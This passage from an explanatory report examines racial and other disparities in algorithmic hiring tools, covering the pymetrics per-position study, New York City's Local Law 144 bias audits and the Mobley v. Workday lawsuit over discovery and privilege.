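| Adverse impact, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
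| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to correct for testing hundreds of positions. This method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of positive results, so roughly four of the 82 positions may be false alarms. They add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

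Chance is a poor explanation for the 82 positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants. There were almost as many Hispanic applicants as Black ones, so small samples should have produced a similar number of false alarms for them, but only six positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants.

Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to those 82 positions, or 25.87% of all their applications. Because some people applied more than once, the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.70%. Stanford HAI's summary of the study confuses the two figures, reporting that 26% of Black applicants applied to these positions. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 14.74% of applications (115,317) and 18.53% of people.

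The positions with a positive result made up a tenth of the total but attracted a quarter of the applications, probably in part because a disparity is easier to detect when a position has many applicants. Suppose a model recommends 58% of 300 white applicants and 40% of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.69, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, it would easily be significant. Some of the 690 positions without a positive result may therefore have had disparities that their samples were too small to confirm.

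The disparities were large where they appeared. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward, a gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 25 points.

Sex alone made much less difference. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men. But when the researchers split the applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, because splitting applicants this way creates more and smaller groups, and each group's rate is compared with the highest rate among them.

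### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The warehouse job fails the four-fifths rule to the disadvantage of white applicants, and the finance job fails it to the disadvantage of Black applicants. When the two jobs are pooled, the disparities cancel out completely, but the higher selection rate for Black applicants at the warehouse does not help a Black applicant who wants the finance job.

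Complete cancellation like this is not the main thing that happened at pymetrics, where only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution mattered more. A gap of 29 points that affects 26% of Black applicants' applications lowers their pooled selection rate by about 7.5 points:

0.259 × 28.8 points ≈ 7.5 points

That is more than the pooled gap of 5.8 points between Black and white applicants. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the most selected group for a position was not always white. Still, they show how a very large gap in some jobs can shrink to a ratio of 0.90 once an analyst adds the jobs where the gap was small or absent.

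Grouping similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues pooled positions by broad occupation, the ratios rose above 0.8 in every occupation except architecture and engineering, where they were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, the pooled ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one position in six had adverse impact against them.

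Separate results for each position make sense because pymetrics trains its models on each client's own employees, and the models can differ greatly depending on which employees the client chooses. The federal guidelines also call for analysis by job, since they are meant to determine whether a particular employer's procedure disadvantages a group. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC expects its withdrawal from those guidelines to take effect in January 2027 but does not expect this to change how other agencies apply them. New York City's guidance on bias audits, by contrast, appears to let a vendor combine data from many employers.

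The pooled figure shows whether the vendor's products as a whole recommend one group much less often than another. But an applicant, or an employer worried about a lawsuit, needs the figure for the job in question.

### Applicants whom every model rejected

The researchers could also use the records to follow individual applicants across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the models. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none, which is only about 21 of 522 people.

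If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418⁴), and about one in 6,000 who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation with each position's actual rejection rate and still found significantly more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

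Some overlap was inevitable because employers shared 42 of the models. An applicant scored by the same model twice within 330 days would get the same score, though this rarely happened. More often, different models gave similar scores to the same stored game results.

The same calculation fits the fictitious applications of Kline, Rose and Walters without any excess, and the researchers suggest that a shared vendor may explain the difference. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally attractive, while real applicants differ, and even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. Without a measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, the study cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from agreement about who was suitable.

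At the researchers' request, pymetrics also ran the stored results of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which produced almost 465,000 recommendations and rejections. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers also drew models at random from those that had screened people with overlapping job searches. An applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had decided independently. An outsider could not have run this experiment by applying for jobs, because applicants learn only about the positions they apply to.

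### Why an earlier audit reached a different conclusion

Pymetrics had already paid for an audit of its software in 2020. The auditors came from Northeastern University and included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, the two researchers who had gone to court over their right to test job sites. The company paid in advance through a grant to the university, so the fee could not depend on the result. The auditors could publish whatever they found, but they first had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems.

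Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The four auditors also wrote their own report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues). It does not describe how the company trains its models, because pymetrics considered this information proprietary.

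The auditors had far more access than a customer would. They read the source code and the files in which pymetrics's data scientists had built seven models for clients, though they had the data for only one of the seven. The auditors wanted to check whether the company tested every model against the four-fifths rule before launch and discarded any that failed, as it had promised.

To run that test, pymetrics uses a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and gender, with equal numbers from each group. It checks the pass rates with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. The auditors found that the code did this correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. They then tried to cheat by supplying manipulated data about a client's employees. The software produced either a model that passed the test or no model.

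The auditors found one gap in the software, which let a data scientist skip the test and upload a biased model. Pymetrics relied on people to prevent this, using a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

The company's staff later published an analysis of real applicants. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the staff combined results from different positions and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny.

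| Study | Whose results it used | How it grouped them | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid audit, 2020 | A balanced reference group, before launch | By model | The code enforces the four-fifths rule |
| Pymetrics staff | Real applicants | Combined across positions | No disparity that would prompt scrutiny |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2026 | Real applicants | By position | Adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions |

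All three findings can be true. A model can pass on the reference group and fail on the people who apply. Suppose it recommends 52% of white players and 48% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.92. A bank then advertises a job that attracts a different mix of people, and the same model recommends 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black ones, a ratio of 0.71. If the bank's results are then pooled with those from hundreds of other jobs, the disparity may disappear again.

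Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job, because it consisted of people who had applied to pymetrics's earlier clients and chosen to answer questions about themselves. They were somewhat reassured that the company said it retested models on real applicants after launch and replaced any that failed, but their contract excluded those later tests from the audit.

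The 2026 results show that testing before launch was not enough, but they do not prove that pymetrics neglected the later tests. The company described those tests as annual, so a model could have screened thousands of people before anyone noticed a problem, and those people would remain in the records even if pymetrics then replaced the model. The company may also have used a different standard or pooled the results. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* that the company was actively trying to remove bias but that its algorithms still had some.

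### What the records leave out

Bommasani and colleagues did not know the race of about 60% of the applicants. Pymetrics had told its earlier auditors that more than 75% of players answered its optional questions about race and gender, but clients could decide not to let it ask. Those decisions probably explain much of the missing data, in which case the results mainly describe employers that allowed the questions. The researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people, but the true percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%.

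Many applicants were outside the United States. More came from London than from any other city, and 42% of the employers had accounts in Europe, the Middle East, Africa or Asia-Pacific. The four-fifths rule is still a convenient benchmark for jobs outside the United States, but US employment law would generally not apply to them.

The study also had no data on job performance. The researchers could not tell whether the games predict good work, whether the applicants the models rejected would have done well, or whether another model would have served the employers equally well with less disparity. Those questions matter to the legal defence that a practice is job-related, so adverse impact in 82 positions does not establish that the employers broke the law.

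The researchers also did not know what employers did with the recommendations. They assumed that employers rejected anyone the models did not recommend. That is plausible, but an employer that interviewed only the most highly recommended applicants might have had a larger or smaller racial gap than the study measured.

Stanford HAI's summary goes further than this evidence when it says that such tools "increase racial bias". To show an increase, the researchers would have needed to know whom the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics. The recruiters might have been more or less biased than the models.

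Finally, pymetrics scores applicants on games instead of résumés, so its 10.6% rate can't be used to estimate how often résumé screeners have adverse impact. But the problem with pooling is arithmetic, so it applies to any vendor that reports one figure for many jobs.

### Access that depended on goodwill

No law required pymetrics to share its records. The company was unusually open, and had also published its bias-testing code and paid for the 2020 audit. Harver, another hiring technology company, acquired pymetrics in August 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the findings, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

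The researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025. Because the agreement required them to delete the data and barred them from sharing it, other researchers can check the published calculations but cannot repeat them on the original records without the company's permission. The study also cannot show whether pymetrics's current models are better or worse.

Bommasani and colleagues know of no way to get similar data from other vendors. They also worry that vendors who read their results may refuse to share records, or even stop asking applicants about race. Not asking would be more damaging, because even the vendor could not calculate an impact ratio without those answers. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

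## What do legally required bias audits reveal?

Legally required bias audits can reveal how real applicants fared, which outsiders can't measure themselves. So far they have revealed much less, because few employers publish one, the figures often combine several employers' results, and the race or sex of many applicants is missing. Most of the evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

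### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that fill jobs based at an office in the city, including remote jobs attached to one. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A covered tool produces a simple output, such as a score, label or ranking, from a model in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024) that a formula with weights that people set by hand falls outside the law, even if they chose those weights to discriminate.

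The employer must also use the output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and experience and education 30% each, the law covers its screener. If a second employer buys the same screener but gives the score and experience 40% each, the law does not cover it unless the score can overrule the other criteria.

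Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral, but the text of the rule does give employers a lot of discretion in deciding whether their tools are covered.

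A vendor may arrange an audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure that one took place within the past year.

### What an audit must calculate

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, there are 23 ratios. The employer must post the rates and ratios on its website, along with the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.

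If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. These shares can differ greatly from the shares that pass an employer's actual cut-off. In the invented screener described earlier, the median score was 3, so the published ratio would be 0.71, even for an employer whose cut-off produced a ratio of 0.33.

The law does not require auditors to examine age, disability, religion or pregnancy, so an audit could miss the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in language models. Auditors also don't have to check whether the tool identifies good candidates. The law does not stop an employer from using a tool with a very low impact ratio, such as the 0.33 for Asian women on a "culture fit" score in one of the city's hypothetical examples, although other discrimination laws still apply.

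Auditors must normally use records of real applicants. They may use "test data" instead if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, according to its official answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It also forbids auditors to infer applicants' race or sex. An employer that doesn't ask applicants about their race may therefore end up with an audit based on test data, which gives it a reason not to ask.

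### The city's model audit, line by line

The rule includes an invented audit of a résumé screener as an example of what to calculate. Its figures by race and ethnicity are:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
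| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Every ratio is above 0.8, so the results satisfy the four-fifths rule. But the gap between Black and white applicants is 8 percentage points, and if the two groups had equal chances, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in 100 such samples. The rule does not require auditors to run this kind of significance test.

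When the example splits applicants by both race and sex, one ratio falls below 0.8. Seven of the 17 Native American women were selected, for a ratio of 0.79. That is weak evidence, because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor could also omit this ratio, because the rule requires ratios only for groups that make up at least 2% of the data. The employer would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate and explain the omission.

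The tables also contradict each other. The table above lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 were selected, but the Hispanic men and women in the more detailed table total 395, of whom 172 were selected. Those figures lower the Hispanic impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84. The city's mistake affects nobody because the applicants are invented, but a similar mistake in a real audit would be hard to resolve without the underlying records.

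According to a note under the tables, the tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) measures how much such missing data could affect the results by assigning these people to one group at a time. In the extreme cases, where all 250 were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all. If the 250 resembled the other applicants, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94. That range includes 0.8, so even then the audit can't establish whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

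An applicant who read this audit would still not know how the tool treats people at the company they are applying to, because the vendor combined records from several employers and the company posting the audit had not yet used the tool. The city's guidance does not require those employers to have been hiring for the same type of job, although Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics that pooling can hide large disparities in individual jobs. The tables also don't show whether the groups were equally qualified. Cen and Alur note that the rules leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it, so it isn't always clear whose decisions the figures describe.

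### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

| Published audits or reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
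| Audits missing some applicants' race or sex | 83% |
| Audits that did not identify the job | 62% |
| Audits with no date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Reports based on real applicants | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |

Some audits lacked demographic information for more than half of their applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assigned all of these applicants to one group at a time, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could have been below 0.8.

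Some audits used worthless test data. In at least one, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, which would give every group about the same chance of exceeding the median no matter how biased the real tool was. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that several employers reported identical results for the same vendor's tools. The employers may have legitimately pooled their data, but readers could not tell how much of it, if any, came from each employer. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it harder to follow a tool's results over time.

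### Why a missing report proves little

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

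The 95% of employers with no visible report did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted its report somewhere hard to find, or paid for an audit and kept it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Employers don't have to register their tools or explain why they consider them exempt, so outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

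Selective publication also makes the published results hard to interpret. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and half of the audits contain a ratio below 0.8. If 45 of the 50 employers with good results publish them but only five of the 50 with bad results do, 10% of the published audits will contain a low ratio, compared with 50% of all audits.

Employers have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

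In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. The later figure of 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If each ratio had a 9-in-386 chance of being low, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. The small share of low ratios is therefore not strong evidence that employers are hiding results. The auditors' accounts are better evidence, although they don't show how common the practice is.

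### Auditors whom the audited company pays

The rule disqualifies auditors who helped build or distribute the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose and pay the auditor. The city does not approve or license auditors, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate one.

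An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason not to upset clients, and a client can look for a more lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that judged whether tools "passed" its standards. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool, and some tools passed in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The absence of published failures could reflect leniency, or clients publishing only the passes.

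The company also supplies the data. An auditor can calculate every ratio correctly from a spreadsheet that leaves out a job, a month or a group of rejected applicants. To detect this, the auditor would need to check the spreadsheet against the employer's or vendor's own records, and the law does not guarantee access to them. Groves and colleagues' interviewees described serious difficulty in getting data from employers and vendors. A firm that sells these audits has also criticised the framework. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the law's data requirements, its choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the problems encountered.

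New York could weaken auditors' incentive to please employers by collecting the fees from employers and assigning the auditors itself. In a 2013 study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists found that pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. Even with this change, bias auditors in New York would still need access to the original records.

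### How the city has enforced the law

Enforcement has relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software scored them have little reason to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaints line, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

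The department had also checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Both read the same public documents, so a lack of access cannot explain the difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread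 non-compliance. That is a weak defence because complaints are unlikely to uncover employers that have quietly decided they are exempt.

The department has since gained a more assertive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More investigations are therefore likely, but to prove that the law applies, the department would still have to establish how much weight each employer gives a score. The proposed rules that WilmerHale highlights concern hidden fees and chatbots, not the law's definition of a covered tool.

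### What the audits add

Despite these faults, an audit based on an employer's real applicants contains evidence that no outsider could get by querying a language model or sending out fictitious résumés. It covers the product in use, with its real settings. Unlike the pymetrics study, it also doesn't depend on a vendor's goodwill. More than half of the published audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law has made some unflattering results public.

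The law may also affect companies that publish nothing. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law. They suggest that the law's main benefit may come from making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the software. Abandoning a tool helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are less biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure whether they are.

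Several of these weaknesses have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep all audits in one public place. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. With these changes, a missing report would be much better evidence of a violation.

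### Other states

Other states have mostly imposed different requirements. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell applicants when they use it, but does not require an audit. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which preserves records that plaintiffs could later obtain in a lawsuit. They don't require bias testing either, but they let courts consider whether an employer did any, which gives employers a reason to test.

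Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have required many employers to assess their hiring tools every year and show the assessments to the state attorney general on request. It did not require an independent auditor or publication of the full assessments. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to the end of June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not reflect employers' current duties.

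## What can courts and regulators obtain that researchers cannot?

Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over records of real decisions, which researchers can't get by querying a system. How much they obtain depends on who holds the records and what the law protects. After nearly four years of litigation in a leading US lawsuit over hiring software, the court has not ruled on whether the software is biased. By contrast, New York's financial regulator obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants in a 16-month investigation of a credit card.

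### The lawsuit against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in federal court in San Francisco. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and that its screening tools put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

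Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, partly because Mobley's own experience could not show a broad disparity, according to Proskauer (2024). The plaintiffs' figures for 2024, given in Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), support this reasoning. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers, even without discrimination.

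Mobley's amended complaint added that some rejections had arrived within an hour of his application and outside business hours, which suggested that software had made the decisions. In July 2024 Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. He does not claim that Workday was his prospective employer.

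In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The collective was open to applicants whom Workday's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Applicants can't see whether an employer has turned those features on, so Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that had turned them on. The list had to include users of HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had bought in 2024 and wanted to exclude.

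Workday objected to showing applicants a list of all its customers. Judge Lin let it give a narrower list, of employers that use its AI features, to an outside administrator, who would check applicants' eligibility to join the lawsuit, HR Dive reported. More than 15,000 people have since joined. An outside researcher cannot compel a vendor to disclose such a list.

The plaintiffs' lawyers received a customer list in October 2025 but were slow to use it. Judge Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had sent no subpoenas to third parties, and that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers disputed this and said they were talking to other firms about joining the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit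 Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

Lin has since let more of the case go ahead. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Bussing notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that courts had allowed such claims for years. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

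On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this could protect applicants in other states. One plaintiff can also argue that the software treats signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

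None of these rulings establishes that Workday's software is biased. On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Workday says the allegations are false and its tools do not make hiring decisions. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal, it said its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true, the software could still have a disparate impact, because other details in an application can stand in for those traits, as Gaebler and colleagues found.

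### What the plaintiffs were allowed to see

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. In an order dated 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on several of the plaintiffs' discovery requests in this case.

| What the plaintiffs requested | Ruling | Consequence for proving a disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data, code and results | Privileged | They can't see what Workday found or check its methods |
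| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Not under Workday's control | They must seek it from each employer |
| Workday's own workforce filings | Workday must produce them | They can see who works there, but perhaps not who applied |
| Applicants' names and other application details | Moot | They get no names from which to estimate race or sex |

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not normally the facts discussed in them. The plaintiffs argued that the data used in Workday's bias tests were facts and that code written by data scientists was engineering work. Beeler replied that Workday's lawyers had chosen the data, and that those choices could reveal their legal thinking. She relied on an older case that, as Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* describes it, distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices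 about how to compile and analyse them.

Three other facts helped Workday: it said the tests were meant to get legal advice, it limited access to people who needed the results for that purpose, and it had not sent the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because merely mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough, according to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Lin upheld the order on 24 June.

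Favro recounts in *AI Governance* that Beeler did accept that the tests were relevant, though "not the best evidence". The ruling therefore withholds evidence that might have helped either side. It also leaves unclear how Workday tested for bias. According to an earlier discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Workday told Beeler that it had no group-membership information for the data it used to evaluate bias. It may have estimated applicants' groups or tested in some other way, but outsiders can't check.

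**Customers' applicant data.** A company must produce documents that it possesses or controls. Beeler held that Workday did not control its customers' records because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Workday's standard contract states that customers own their data and lets them ask a court to block disclosure. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that employers may still have to produce the same records under a subpoena. But some employers that the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work this out.

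The rulings on bias tests and customer data together limit the plaintiffs more than either would alone. Workday doesn't have to produce raw applicant data, even though they aren't privileged. It does control the data its lawyers selected for testing, but those are privileged.

Large US employers file an annual report called the EEO-1, which counts employees by job category, race and sex. Judge Beeler ordered Workday to produce its reports, along with documents for the office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the filings may show whether it knew about possible disparities.

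A headcount cannot show how the software treated applicants. Suppose 10% of the people a company hires are Black. If 10% of its applicants were also Black, the impact ratio is 1.00. If 20% of them were, it is only 0.44:

(0.10 ÷ 0.20) ÷ (0.90 ÷ 0.80) = 0.44

The EEO-1 is even less informative than this example because it counts all employees, including people hired before the company started using the software. It also doesn't record age, the basis of the collective action. The contractor documents could be more useful if they include applicants, but they would still cover only one employer.

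### The incentive to test through lawyers

The ruling gives companies a reason to have their lawyers run bias tests. A company may be able to keep bad results from plaintiffs, and if the results are good, it can commission a separate test and publish that one. Maatman and colleagues advise companies that use AI in hiring to put lawyers in charge of testing to preserve the privilege. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, recommends keeping tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulatory compliance.

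A reasonable argument for the privilege is that a company may decide not to test if it expects the results to become evidence against it, which would leave applicants no better off. With the privilege, it can look for problems, discuss them frankly with its lawyers, and perhaps fix them before they harm more people. Plaintiffs can still test the raw data themselves.

That last point is much weaker when plaintiffs can't get the raw data. The privilege also doesn't require a company to fix anything. A vendor could learn that its screener disadvantages older applicants, decide that a lawsuit is unlikely, and keep selling the screener.

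But the privilege has limits. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing it by telling the court that its tests found no bias. Workday can therefore keep the details of its tests private, but would struggle to use them in its defense. Routine compliance tests are also harder to protect, and other courts, which are not bound by Beeler's order, have refused to extend the privilege to AI-related material when lawyers played little part in creating it.

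Legislators could reduce the incentive by requiring companies to send specified test results to a regulator. A company could still run private tests with its lawyers, but it could not easily claim that the required results were confidential legal advice.

### Is there enough evidence for a group lawsuit?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which can decide the claims of many people who have not individually joined. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

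Workday argues there is no common practice to judge. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them with different training data, and that each employer chooses which to use and how.

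These differences are a problem for the plaintiffs. Models from one vendor, pymetrics, had adverse impact in some jobs and not in others, so evidence about one Workday customer may not apply to another. A court could deny certification for this reason without deciding whether any of the software was fair. If applicants then had to sue separately over each employer's settings, many would have claims too small to justify the cost of proving them.

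Workday also says that most people in the collective have no evidence that its AI features scored them. According to its filing, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery don't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. This is Workday's account, but missing age data would be a serious gap in an age discrimination case. The expert might be able to estimate age from graduation dates if the records include them.

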